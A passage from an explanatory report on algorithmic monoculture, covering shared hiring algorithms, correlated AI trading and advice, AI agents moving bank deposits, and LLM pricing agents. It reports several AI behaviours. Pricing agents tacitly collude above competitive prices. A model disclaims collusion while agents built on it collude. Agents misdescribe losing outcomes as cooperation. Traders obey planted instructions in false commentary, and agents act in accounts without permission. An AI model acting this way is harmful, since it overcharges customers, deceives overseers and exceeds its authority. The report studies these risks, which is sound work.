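| Firm uses a recruiter | 44.2% | 43.3% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.0% | 43.7% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each ends up with 43.7% instead of 44.2%. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, with the algorithm in place of the new road. If the algorithm ranks the excellent candidate last, both firms miss that candidate, whereas a second recruiter would have given them another chance.

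The general proof needs two conditions. First, when two rankings are equally accurate, the firm that hires second must do better with an independent ranking than with the next name on its rival's list. Second, that firm must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate available.

If an algorithm starts out exactly as accurate as a recruiter and gradually improves, it reaches a point where a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with either method. A firm using a recruiter does better if its rival also uses one, so at that point both firms would gain by going back to recruiters together. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, each firm strictly prefers it, even though both would still do better if they both used recruiters.

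The result does not hold if the algorithm is much better than the recruiters, because its accuracy then outweighs the loss of independence. The conditions for the result are always met in the Mallows model but not in every model of ranking errors, and in some cases firms do better by sharing an algorithm. The result also depends on the assumption that firms agree on what makes a good candidate and simply follow their rankings. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that firms can do much better if they account for their rivals' use of the same ranking.

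The losses also seem to be modest. In one of Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan's (2021) examples the loss is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, the average value of a hire falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) extends the model to any number of firms and algorithms. It proves that firms choosing for themselves always achieve at least half of the best possible total, provided that no hire has negative value and that rankings are more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. This rules out a catastrophic loss within the model but still allows a large one.

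### Is a shared model worse than what it replaces?

Raghavan helped start this line of research, but he and Hedden now argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. If 90 firms each hire one person from a pool of 100, ten people stay jobless whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Using different algorithms doesn't protect any particular person either, since someone whom every firm ranks second can still end up without a job. The ten-employer calculation therefore applies more to interviews, or to decisions with a fixed pass mark, than to the number of people in work. Hedden and Raghavan extend the point to loans, reasoning that lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend. This extension seems weaker, because a lender that finds too few acceptable borrowers can put its money elsewhere.

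Kim and colleagues found some support for the more favourable view when they simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 employers, each with one job to fill. Successful applicants got employers they liked better when every employer used the same model, because the applicants it favoured received many offers and could choose among them. With a shared model, an applicant who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as one who sent a single application, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random. A shared model may therefore reduce the advantage of people with the time to apply everywhere. Employers made the best hires when each used one of five recent models from five different companies. They made the worst hires of any model-based arrangement when all used the same randomly chosen model. The recent models' errors were more alike than those of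 a random mix would have been, but their greater accuracy more than made up for this.

Hedden and Raghavan point out that human recruiters tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent, so a shared model may replace biases that were already shared. One algorithm is also easier to inspect and correct than thousands of recruiters. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, the best hires came from a single system that averaged many independent assessments, ahead of firms that each used their own assessment. But firms may be unable to supply those independent assessments if they have let their recruiters go because the model looked good enough.

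Hedden and Raghavan find it harder to answer the objection that a monoculture may stop learning. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options, each picking whichever had the better record so far. When everybody saw the same record, an unlucky start could put people off the better option for good. When separate groups kept separate records, it was more likely that at least one group would keep trying the better option, and society as a whole identified it more often. In practice, large platforms deliberately experiment, and people who ignore recommendations also generate new information.

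### What keeps decisions different

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno write that, besides the model itself, whether shared advice leads to shared decisions depends on the number of suppliers, how much the advice is tailored to each person, how varied people's questions are, and how often they act on the answers. Distrust of algorithms also helps limit shared mistakes, because people who reject a model's advice don't repeat its errors.

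Prompt wording has a limited effect on how similar the responses are. When Schaeffer and colleagues worded requests for metaphors to encourage originality, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. A provider could build such instructions into its product so that users don't have to add them.

Personal details probably make the answers vary more, since a chatbot given its user's age and debts has reason to advise a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old differently about their savings. But different answers can still contain the same mistake. If the model overrates shares, it may tell the younger saver to hold 90% in shares instead of 80%, and the older one 50% instead of 40%. Both portfolios are then too risky, and both savers lose more than they should if prices fall.

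Two firms cannot hire the same person, so even firms that rank candidates identically have to move down the list. Investing has no such limit, so thousands of investors can try to sell the same company's shares in the same minute.

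## Correlated trading and synchronised selling in financial markets

When many investors sell shares at once, they find buyers only at lower prices. The lower prices can set off more selling, because many investors follow rules that require selling after a fall. Each rule protects the investor who uses it, but together the rules can turn a modest fall into a crash.

### How a fall can feed on itself

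Imagine a saver who has $100 and never wants to have less than $80. The saver's rule is to hold shares worth 2.5 times the $20 difference, or $50, and keep the rest in cash. If shares fall by 10%, the saver has $95 left and the difference shrinks to $15, so the rule allows only $37.50 in shares. The saver holds $45 worth and has to sell $7.50 of them.

One saver's sale has no visible effect on the price. But suppose so many investors follow such rules that every fall of 1% causes enough selling to push prices down by another 0.5%. That causes a further fall of 0.25%, and so on, until the total comes to 2%. In general, if each fall causes another that is k times as large, the total is the first fall multiplied by 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1 and has no limit if k is 1 or more. The total is five times the first fall if k is 0.8 and twenty times if k is 0.95.

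Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, works out that k rises with the share of the market that follows the rule, the amount each investor sells after a fall, and the effect of each sale on the price. In real markets, an order four times as large moves the price only about twice as far, which usually stops the spiral early. However, buyers tend to withdraw when prices swing widely, and each sale then moves the price more.

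Other rules have a similar effect. A fund with a volatility target sells shares when prices swing more than usual, whatever the reason. Kohli cites an estimate that up to $2 trillion is under some form of volatility management.

### The crashes of 1987 and 2010

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 22.6%, its largest one-day fall. Many institutions were using portfolio insurance, which worked much like the saver's rule. According to Kohli, they managed $60 to $90 billion this way, and a handful of them accounted for a large share of the selling.

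Portfolio insurance probably deepened the crash, but it didn't start it. Prices had already been falling for several days after poor trade figures and rising interest rates, and shares also fell heavily in countries where hardly anyone used the product. The insured funds made only a minority of that day's sales. Gerard Gennotte and Hayne Leland, a co-inventor of portfolio insurance, later suggested that these sales could still do so much damage because other investors could not tell that a formula was behind them, took them for a sign of bad news, and held back from buying.

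The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 was much shorter. The Dow fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, mostly within minutes, and recovered most of the loss before the day ended. Nothing had happened to the companies in the index. According to US regulators, a fund manager had started a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts on a day when traders were already nervous. The program set its pace by the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and quickly passed them on to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

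Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues studied the trading records of the 2010 flash crash and found that high-frequency traders, who are often blamed for it, did not change their behaviour when prices fell. These traders made the fall worse but did not set it off. A trader in London later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders that day, though these alone probably could not have caused the crash.

Neither crash involved systems that learn or read. The Flash Crash is a better example of programs reacting to one another than of programs making the same mistake. August 2007 is a closer precedent for algorithmic monoculture, because funds that chose shares by statistical methods had ended up with similar holdings. When some had to sell, they drove down the value of what the others held.

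### When every trader reads the same news

Language models can interpret text, which fixed formulas cannot do. Two funds with different rules may therefore sell at the same time if their models interpret the same article in the same way.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 invented trading situations that varied in the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. Buying a share that costs less than it is worth is correct, so the researchers removed the part of each model's trades that the gap explained and compared the rest.

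Pairs of more capable models were more alike in their remaining behaviour, with capability measured by general rather than financial tests. Capability and whether the models came from the same company together explained 48% or 58% of the variation between pairs, depending on the test. Capability was a strong predictor, but coming from the same company made no clear difference. Averaging over any number of such models would remove only about half of the variation in a single model's behaviour, about as much as averaging over two independent traders.

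Coming from the same company did matter in Kim and colleagues' much larger comparison. This test could easily have missed such an effect, because seven models make only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them. Some of the agreement between capable models may also reflect sound analysis rather than error, since two good analysts would both respond to a price trend or to news of higher volatility.

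Ross and colleagues simulated a market in a single share over 100 rounds to see how such agreement affects prices. Some traders were copies of one model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small Gemini model), and the rest bought and sold at random. The share's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and dropped to 90 after two thirds. The AI traders saw recent prices, their own cash and shares, and a rough estimate of the true value.

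The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. In markets with no random traders, the average gap was 1.33 with Gemini, 1.69 with Haiku and 2.10 with Sonnet. Gemini had the smallest gap because it placed the largest orders when the price was wrong, while Sonnet, the most capable of the three, traded most cautiously. Similar behaviour helped here because the traders were all correcting the same error.

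The researchers then added eight pieces of commentary to what every AI trader read in each round. When the commentary was vague and mixed, the AI traders still kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did. In another version, all eight pieces claimed that the estimate of the share's value was 25% to 30% too high and told the traders to use a lower one. When the true value rose to 120, a trader who believed this would put it at around 90 and sell, although the right decision was to buy. With only AI traders in the market, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Sonnet traded in the right direction 42% of the time, which is worse than chance, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini.

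This is a harsh test because real investors rarely read eight commentaries that all agree. The false commentaries also included instructions, so the result partly measures how readily the models follow instructions. The random traders could not be misled because they read nothing, and there were no human traders for comparison. Three models are also too few to show that more capable ones do more damage in a market. The experiment does show that traders who improve a market when their information is sound can make the same market worse than random traders would when they all receive the same false information.

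### When investors can follow the crowd

Investors can also make the same mistakes by copying one another. Hansen and Lee (2025) of the US Federal Reserve tested this in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated an experiment originally run with 32 finance professionals in London, using four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon in place of the professionals.

In this experiment, traders deal in an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each receives a private signal of the asset's value that is right 70% of the time. They trade one after another in groups of eight, and everyone can see the earlier trades. Traders herd when they ignore their own signal and do what most earlier traders did.

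In one version, the price fully reflects what the earlier trades reveal, so traders should always follow their own signals. The AI agents did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. The professionals made the same trade whatever their signal in 19% of decisions. The agents did this in 9%, and in those cases they always traded against the crowd. In a second version, the price adjusts too slowly and herding is sometimes profitable. The agents followed their signals in 97% of decisions and never herded, while the professionals followed theirs in 51%.

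The agents acted independently partly because they failed to learn from others. In one round, a series of sales had pushed the price down to about 15.5. An agent with an unfavourable signal still chose to buy, reasoning that a 30% chance of the asset being worth 100 made it worth 30. It overlooked that the earlier sales made a value of 100 much less likely.

In another version of the experiment, Hansen and Lee told the agents when theory favoured herding. The agents then herded in 47% of decisions in the market with the slow price, and earned about four times as much as before. Telling them only to act as professionals who maximise profit made little difference. But firms will probably tune their trading systems to exploit any information in other people's trades, which could bring herding back.

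In a further test, red stood for good news and green for bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong despite clear instructions about what the colours meant, but the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. If thousands of investors had used the older model, they would all have traded in the wrong direction without copying one another.

### When leaving first pays

Investors sometimes have good reason to care about what others do. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues studied a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom can withdraw early. Anyone who withdraws receives 1, but the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay this because it cannot sell them quickly at full price. The investors who stay bear the loss.

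Suppose the fund's investments will eventually pay 1.20 per investor if everybody stays, which is better than taking 1 now. If the other 29 leave, an investor who stays receives only about 0.79. Staying and leaving are equally good if exactly 20 others leave. Everyone staying is therefore stable, and so is everyone leaving, much as in a bank run.

The researchers compared two kinds of AI investor. One learned by trial and error over 500,000 rounds, keeping a running estimate of how much staying in the fund and leaving it had paid. Trading firms already use such methods. The other was DeepSeek's R1, a language model that read a description of the fund and reasoned about it without practice.

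Both the trial-and-error learners and the language models left when the fund's prospects were poor and stayed when they were very good. In between, the trial-and-error learners all made the same choice, staying if the investments would pay more than about 1.12 and leaving otherwise. The language models split, because some expected the rest to stay and some planned for the worst. They agreed more when each received its own slightly inaccurate signal about the fund, because each could then reason that the others would leave if their signals fell below a certain level.

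The language models and the trial-and-error learners differed most when the fund could fail, so that its investments paid either 2 or nothing, with the same average return as before. This barely affected the language models, which reasoned about the average. The trial-and-error learners came to withdraw together, even when staying would have paid more on average whatever the others did.

Their method of learning explains why. Each time the fund fails, a learner lowers its estimate of what staying pays by 10%. If the fund succeeds 80% of the time and nobody leaves, staying pays 1.60 on average, but five failures in a row reduce an estimate of 1.60 to 0.94, below the certain payment of 1. The chance that any given five rounds all fail is only about 1 in 3,000, but the training is long enough for it to happen. The learner then starts to leave, and as it experiments less and less, it rarely tries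 staying again, so its estimate remains too low. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which avoided even cold stoves after sitting on a hot one.

The three studies seem to disagree about whether AI makes investors move together because they tested different things. Hansen and Lee gave each agent its own information, so the agents could only make the same mistake by copying one another, which they rarely did. Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same commentary, so the agents could make the same mistake without copying. Both results may arise because the agents rely more on the information they are given than on what other investors are doing, which protects them from following the crowd but leaves them exposed to a false report. In the fund study, the learning agents left the fund together because similar training had taught each of them to avoid the same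 risk. A market full of AI investors could therefore have fewer bubbles than today's and still be more vulnerable to bad data or badly designed training.

### Shared opinions and shared safety rules

An AI adviser recommends which shares to buy, and it usually also applies rules that limit a client's losses. Kohli, an independent researcher, built a simulation to find out whether the recommendations or the rules cause market-wide selling when many clients have similar advisers.

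The simulated advisers choose among 20 large US companies, whose returns come from real data for 1990 to 2022. Half the advisers sell when volatility rises above a target, and 30% halve a client's holdings after a loss of 15%. Clients consult their advisers more often after large price movements.

The advisers' opinions are not very diverse. In September 2026, one provider accounted for 80.5% of chatbot use worldwide. Kohli combined this figure with Ross and colleagues' measurements of agreement between models, and assumed that 40% of the variation in advice comes from clients' personal circumstances. By this estimate, the opinions behind any number of portfolios are about as diverse as those of two independent investors. Spreading the clients evenly over very many providers would raise the equivalent number of independent investors only to 3.5, because models from different companies also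 agree.

Kohli measured how far AI advisers' own trading pushed the whole market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The fall was 0.6% when AI-advised clients owned 1% of the market, 1.4% when they owned 5% and 2.2% when they owned 15%. It was about one and a half to two times as large as with older automated advisers that held the same opinions but reviewed each portfolio once a month. It did not grow when more clients used the same provider.

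The advisers' opinions mattered so little because they are mostly about which shares are better than others. An adviser that prefers one company buys its shares and sells another's, which can distort both prices but leaves the market as a whole roughly unchanged. An adviser applying a risk rule recommends holding fewer shares of every kind. Since all the advisers measure the same volatility in similar ways, many of them sell at once.

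The table shows how various changes affected these extreme falls when AI-advised clients owned 5% of the market.

| Change | Effect on extreme falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2% |
| Much more personalised advice | +6% |
| A large amount of random noise in each adviser's opinions | +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| A limit on AI advisers' share of trading on busy days | −35% |
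| Different settings for each client's risk rules | −52% |
| Slower trades, the limit and varied settings together | −63% |

The effect of having ten providers was too small to distinguish from zero. The combined remedy had no measurable cost for clients and reduced extreme falls by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions. With the other two measures in place, the trading limit took effect on only 0.7% of days. Varied settings worked best against rules that react to volatility, and slower trading against rules that react to losses. In either case, clients would keep their protection but would no longer all use it at once.

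Having more providers did help when one of them failed. Kohli simulated a five-day error that made a provider's advice too pessimistic. The market fell by 1.05% if the provider served 80% of clients, but by only 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. If every provider made the same error, for example because of a false news report, the market fell by more than 1.2% regardless of the number of providers. This agrees with Ross and colleagues' findings and qualifies the claim that shared opinions do not cause market-wide selling, because they can when the opinion is about the whole market.

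Kohli also replayed past crises with AI-advised clients owning 10% of the market. The clients deepened the crash of early 2020, in which these shares lost about 40%, by almost nine percentage points. In the slower decline of 2008, they slightly raised the market's lowest point because they had sold early and started to buy back before the market reached it.

These results come from one author's calibrated simulation, and there are not yet enough data on real AI-advised trading to check them. The simulated advisers follow equations and are not language models. The simulation also leaves out professional traders who might buy when prices fall too far, or sell early because they expect the advisers to sell. Finally, it assumes that opinions and risk rules are separate. A real language model might respond to news of a crash by moving every client into cash, and selling based on that opinion would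 have the same effect as a risk rule.

Across 240 simulated economies, the concentration of providers did not help predict later extreme falls. An index that combined the advisers' total buying and selling with market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the differences in these falls between economies. If these results hold, counting providers alone would not help a regulator anticipate such falls. Firms could report the advisers' total buying and selling without revealing any client's trades.

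### AI agents and bank deposits

Today, little of this selling could happen without people. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November 2026 that firms were not yet widely using generative AI to trade autonomously (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). Individual investors are more likely to ask AI for advice and then trade themselves. In a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors, which Kohli cites, 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions, but only 22% used them for help with portfolio decisions.

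Bank deposits may be a more immediate concern, because moving them takes no skill in trading. A bank lends out most of its deposits for years and keeps only a small part in cash. If many depositors want their money back at once, the bank has to sell assets at a loss, which gives the remaining depositors a reason to leave too. Banks rely on most people leaving their money where it is, even when another bank pays more interest. Runs can already be very fast without AI. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day.

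EconoTimes reports that Barr (2026), in the 16 November speech *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, warned that AI agents might notice a better interest rate or signs of trouble at a bank and move deposits automatically, which would leave banks and regulators less time to respond. Large banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable permission. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報, in *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), reports that Barr thought a run could take place within minutes. Barr called for safeguards including explicit consent for specific actions and technical limits on what agents can do.

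In the same speech, Barr said that traders who use a few models trained on overlapping data might respond to news in similar ways, so a shared flaw or manipulated input could disrupt markets. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the contacts the Federal Reserve surveyed for its latest stability report named AI as a major risk. They cited cyberattacks, the complex financing of AI companies and a possible fall in AI profits, so the figure gives little indication of how many expect AI agents to sell or withdraw money together.

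Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical obstacles and depositors' inertia make AI agents unlikely to cause bank runs soon. But inertia protects banks only until depositors give an agent standing permission to move their money to the best rate, because they then have to make the effort only once. Deposit insurance is a stronger protection because it removes most small savers' reason to flee a weak bank, though they would still have a reason to move to one that pays more. If millions of agents moved deposits for that reason on the same morning, a healthy bank could lose much of its funding without any panic.

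### Speculators that learn to hold back

AI traders can also distort prices by learning to compete less. Speculators who know a share is underpriced normally rush to buy it, which quickly corrects the price and limits each one's profit. If they all buy slowly, the price stays wrong for longer and their combined profit is larger. Each could earn more by buying faster than the others, so human speculators would usually need an agreement to keep buying slowly.

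Hansen and Lee describe simulations by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji in which trading algorithms reached this result by trial and error and earned more than they would have under competition. Anand and colleagues compare these algorithms with their own investors, which also learned by trial and error. Both groups settled on behaviour that standard theory would not predict, but the trading algorithms profited from it, while the investors pulled out of the fund and earned less.

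Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes newer research by Dou and Goldstein on how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Kohli's simulated advisers also sell after falls. If speculators could predict these sales, they would have a reason to push prices down first and buy back at lower prices afterwards. Predictable safety rules could therefore encourage speculators to cause the kind of fall the rules are meant to guard against.

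## Pricing and bargaining agents that respond to one another

Speculators who hold back from buying when a share is cheap gain at other investors' expense. Shops and landlords can similarly gain at their customers' expense if they all avoid cutting prices. Competition law in most countries forbids them to agree to do this, but sellers who watch one another's prices may not need an agreement.

### How prices can stay high without an agreement

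Two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each sets its price every morning. When both charge a high price, each earns 100 a day. If one undercuts the other, it takes most of the customers and earns 160 that day. The next morning the other cuts its price too, and from then on both charge the competitive price and each earns 60 a day. At that price, neither could earn more by changing its price alone.

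Whether undercutting pays depends on how much a station values later profits. Its discount factor, δ, is how much a profit of 1 tomorrow is worth to it today. Keeping the high price is worth 100 + 100δ + 100δ² + …, which equals 100/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 160 + 60δ/(1 − δ).

| Discount factor δ | Value of keeping the high price | Value of undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 220 |
| 0.6 | 250 | 250 |
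| 0.9 | 1,000 | 700 |

In general, let C be a seller's profit when all keep the price high, D its profit while it undercuts the others, and N its profit at the competitive price. Keeping the high price is at least as good as undercutting if

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

Here the threshold is 60/100, or 0.6. Economists call it tacit collusion when the prospect of retaliation keeps prices above the competitive level without any agreement. They call such prices supracompetitive.

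Retaliation deters a seller only if its rival notices the price cut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds the probability ρ that the rival notices to the condition, so the threshold discount factor becomes (D − C)/((D − C) + ρ(C − N)). A petrol station whose rival notices only half of its price cuts would need a discount factor of 0.75 instead of 0.6.

Prices usually stay down because sellers miss each other's price cuts, respond late, or don't expect a response. Software reduces all three problems because it can check rivals' prices all day and respond to a cut within minutes. In practice, impatience is rarely what keeps prices down, since a firm that discounts future profits by 10% a year and reprices daily has a daily discount factor of about 0.9997.

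The condition shows only that high prices can last. The two stations could also charge the competitive price forever, since neither would gain by raising its price alone. Theory doesn't settle which outcome a particular pair of pricing programs will reach, so researchers have run such programs against each other.

### The experiments with GPT-4 and GPT-5.2

A 2020 experiment by Emilio Calvano and co-authors made this a concern for regulators. Two programs priced competing products that cost 1 each to make. The competitive price was about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would charge, was about 1.92. The programs learned by trial and error, as the investors in Anand and colleagues' fund did, and each based its price on what both had charged in the previous round. They settled on prices well above the competitive level, though nobody had programmed them to cooperate.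 When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single round, the other cut its price too, and then both prices went back up. Calvano and co-authors interpreted the second program's cut as punishment for the first program's undercutting.

Such programs learn slowly. Training in this experiment ended only once a program's strategy had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds, and few shops could afford to experiment that much on real customers. Language models don't need this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two copies of GPT-4 into the same market for 300 rounds in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last updated August 2026).

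Each copy set one firm's price. It was told its own cost, the prices both firms had charged in the last 100 rounds, and its own sales and profits, but not how demand depended on price. It could also write down plans and insights for its next turn. The instructions, written in everyday language, were to earn the highest possible long-run profit. They did not mention cooperation, retaliation or price wars, or reveal that the competitor was a computer. The copies could communicate only through their prices.

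Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The other suggested trying risky or aggressive prices and pointed out that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. Agents given the second version charged an average of 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and the monopoly price. Agents given the first version charged much more, in some runs more than the monopoly price, and the two firms' profits were close to the maximum they could have earned together.

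When Fish and colleagues directly asked the agents with the first version whether a lower price sells more, they answered in all 20 trials that it does. The second version therefore changed what the agents emphasised without giving them new information. A shop owner would have trouble predicting such effects. Asking the model doesn't help either, since ChatGPT told the researchers in October 2024 that it would not lead a seller into collusion.

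Another version of the instructions included the statement that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. In theory, this should make undercutting more attractive, but the average price stayed at 1.69. The agents' plans mentioned price wars more often, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the future.

Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' written plans mentioned price wars, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one. Because a model's stated reasons can be misleading, Fish and colleagues tested whether such sentences affected prices. They returned to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, deleted its insights, and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039, which the researchers put at about 5% of the difference between the monopoly price and cost. Sentences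 about undercutting lowered prices by almost as much, so deleting the insights cannot explain both results. The written plans therefore influence prices, but an effect of this size accounts for only part of the gap between the agents' prices and competitive ones.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. The effect was weaker than it had been two years earlier, but profits were still 22% above the competitive level, compared with 51% for a perfect monopoly.

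Wording also affected the prices set by a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, though its prices were lower. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested the model with the original instructions. With the first version, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second version, the average price was slightly below the competitive price.

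### Do the agents punish price cuts?

High prices don't prove tacit collusion, because agents may also charge too much when they misjudge the market or have stopped trying lower prices. A new competitor can win customers by undercutting sellers who are merely mistaken, but undercutting may be unprofitable against sellers who retaliate.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated Calvano's experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. On average, prices settled about two-thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. When one program was forced to cut its price, its rival nearly always cut too, and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 98% of pairs. But in 960 pairs, the rival also cut its price when the other program was forced to raise its own, which is hard to explain as punishment for undercutting. When the researchers matched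 programs with partners they had not trained with, prices fell to only 13% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price.

Undercutting for one round, as in the original test, lost money in 92% of pairs, but a competitor that knew exactly how its partner would respond could have planned a sequence of prices that earned 17.5% more on average. The programs kept charging high prices because they no longer tried anything else.

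Simulations with a newer learning method give more support to the idea that pricing programs keep prices high by punishing price cuts. In Frick (2026), *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, programs could reach high prices within 50,000 rounds, and in 36% of simulations they had learned punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable. In the other simulations, the gain from such a cut was typically a few hundredths of a percent. Frick considered only one-round cuts, so more sophisticated strategies might still have been profitable.

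Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested language models by copying a market partway through a run. In one copy, they forced a seller to cut its price by 10% for one round, then compared its rival's next price in the two copies. A rival that maximizes only its current profit would match about 30% to 40% of the cut, so only a larger response suggests punishment.

Of nine prompted pricing agents, only Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.2 responded more strongly than that. Qwen3-32B did so even when instructed to consider only the current round, so its response was probably not punishment. GPT-5.2 matched the cut in full, but not when only the current round counted. It reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Its average profit was 14% above the competitive level, which could be chance with so few sessions. This result contradicts Fish and colleagues' 22% less than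 it first appears to, especially since prices in two sessions were still falling when the test ended.

For most of the other models, high prices seem to have had a less strategic cause. Multiplying every amount by ten, as if the market had switched currency, should make no difference to a seller, but in six of seven cases it changed how far prices were above the competitive level, probably because the models tended to produce particular numbers. Tran and Yu also question one of Fish and colleagues' arguments that the agents were punishing each other, which is that each agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price. They found the same pattern in an agent instructed to consider only the current round, which therefore had nothing to gain from punishing anyone.

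They then trained two versions of a small language model. The first trained against a rival that always copied its last price, and learned to keep its price high but never to respond to a price cut. The second trained against a rival that kept undercutting it, and learned to match the cuts. When each version later faced a copy of itself, both earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. Undercutting the first version was profitable, while undercutting the second by 10% lost money, though only in four of nine training runs. A regulator who saw only the prices could not tell the two markets apart.

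### When the sellers differ

Fish and colleagues mostly matched identical agents, whereas real competitors have different goals, data and software. Keppo and colleagues varied these one at a time in the same market, running each arrangement ten times. Their agents used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. The instructions gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient agents a factor of 0.

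| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% |

With unequal data, the agent that could not see its rival's prices stayed at about 1.60 in a typical run. The other agent first tried a higher price, got no response, and settled at 1.55. Different model sizes did not have this effect. The larger model led by keeping its price steady, and the smaller one followed by gradually moving towards it.

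More sellers should make tacit collusion harder, because each has more customers to gain by undercutting. If products are identical and the cheapest seller takes the whole market, the lowest discount factor that sustains collusion rises from 0.5 with two sellers to 0.8 with five. The last three percentages in the table understate how high prices were, because they use the competitive price for two sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) calculates a competitive price of only 1.33 for four sellers in the same market, and the same formula gives about 1.31 for five. Four agents therefore charged about 23% above the competitive price. Five charged about 15% above it, even though the 1.51 in the table is only the cheapest seller's price in the last round. Additional sellers brought prices down a long way from the peak with three, but not to the competitive level.

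The effect of other differences between agents also depends on the model. When Keppo and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price. Unequal patience lowered the markup only to 36%, and unequal data to 42%. A short instruction to avoid collusion brought prices down almost to cost, far below the competitive level, but a firm would have little reason to add it voluntarily.

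Lee tested whether sellers compete more when they buy their models from different companies. Four sellers used the cheapest Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models, with reasoning off or at its minimum, in 11 combinations. Lee measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits the sellers captured. Four copies of Claude captured 79%, four of Gemini 72% and four of DeepSeek 24%. Two Gemini and two Claude agents captured 92%, while one agent of each of the four kinds captured 2%. On average, mixed markets captured 31% and uniform ones 40%, a difference that could be due to chance. A regulator who encouraged firms to use different suppliers could therefore raise or lower prices, depending on which models the firms chose.

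Some of these markets benefited neither customers nor firms. The GPT agents captured none of the extra profit because in 14 of 20 runs their prices drifted to about 3, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, and drove customers away. Prices in four of the 20 Gemini markets stayed at 3.00, where every Gemini agent had opened. Each firm in those four markets earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, yet the agents described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

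The way a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as the choice of model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets in which sellers offer identical products and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that read the full history of both sellers' prices and posted a new price each round could keep prices high. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents saw summaries of their own profits and only occasionally updated a set of probabilities for choosing prices. This second setup is cheaper to run, so some firms may adopt it to save money.

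### Petrol stations and markups

Evidence from real markets is older and mostly concerns simpler software. The best-known study, by Stephanie Assad and co-authors (2024), covers German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. According to Lee's summary, profit margins in places with two competing stations rose after both adopted the software, but not when only one did.

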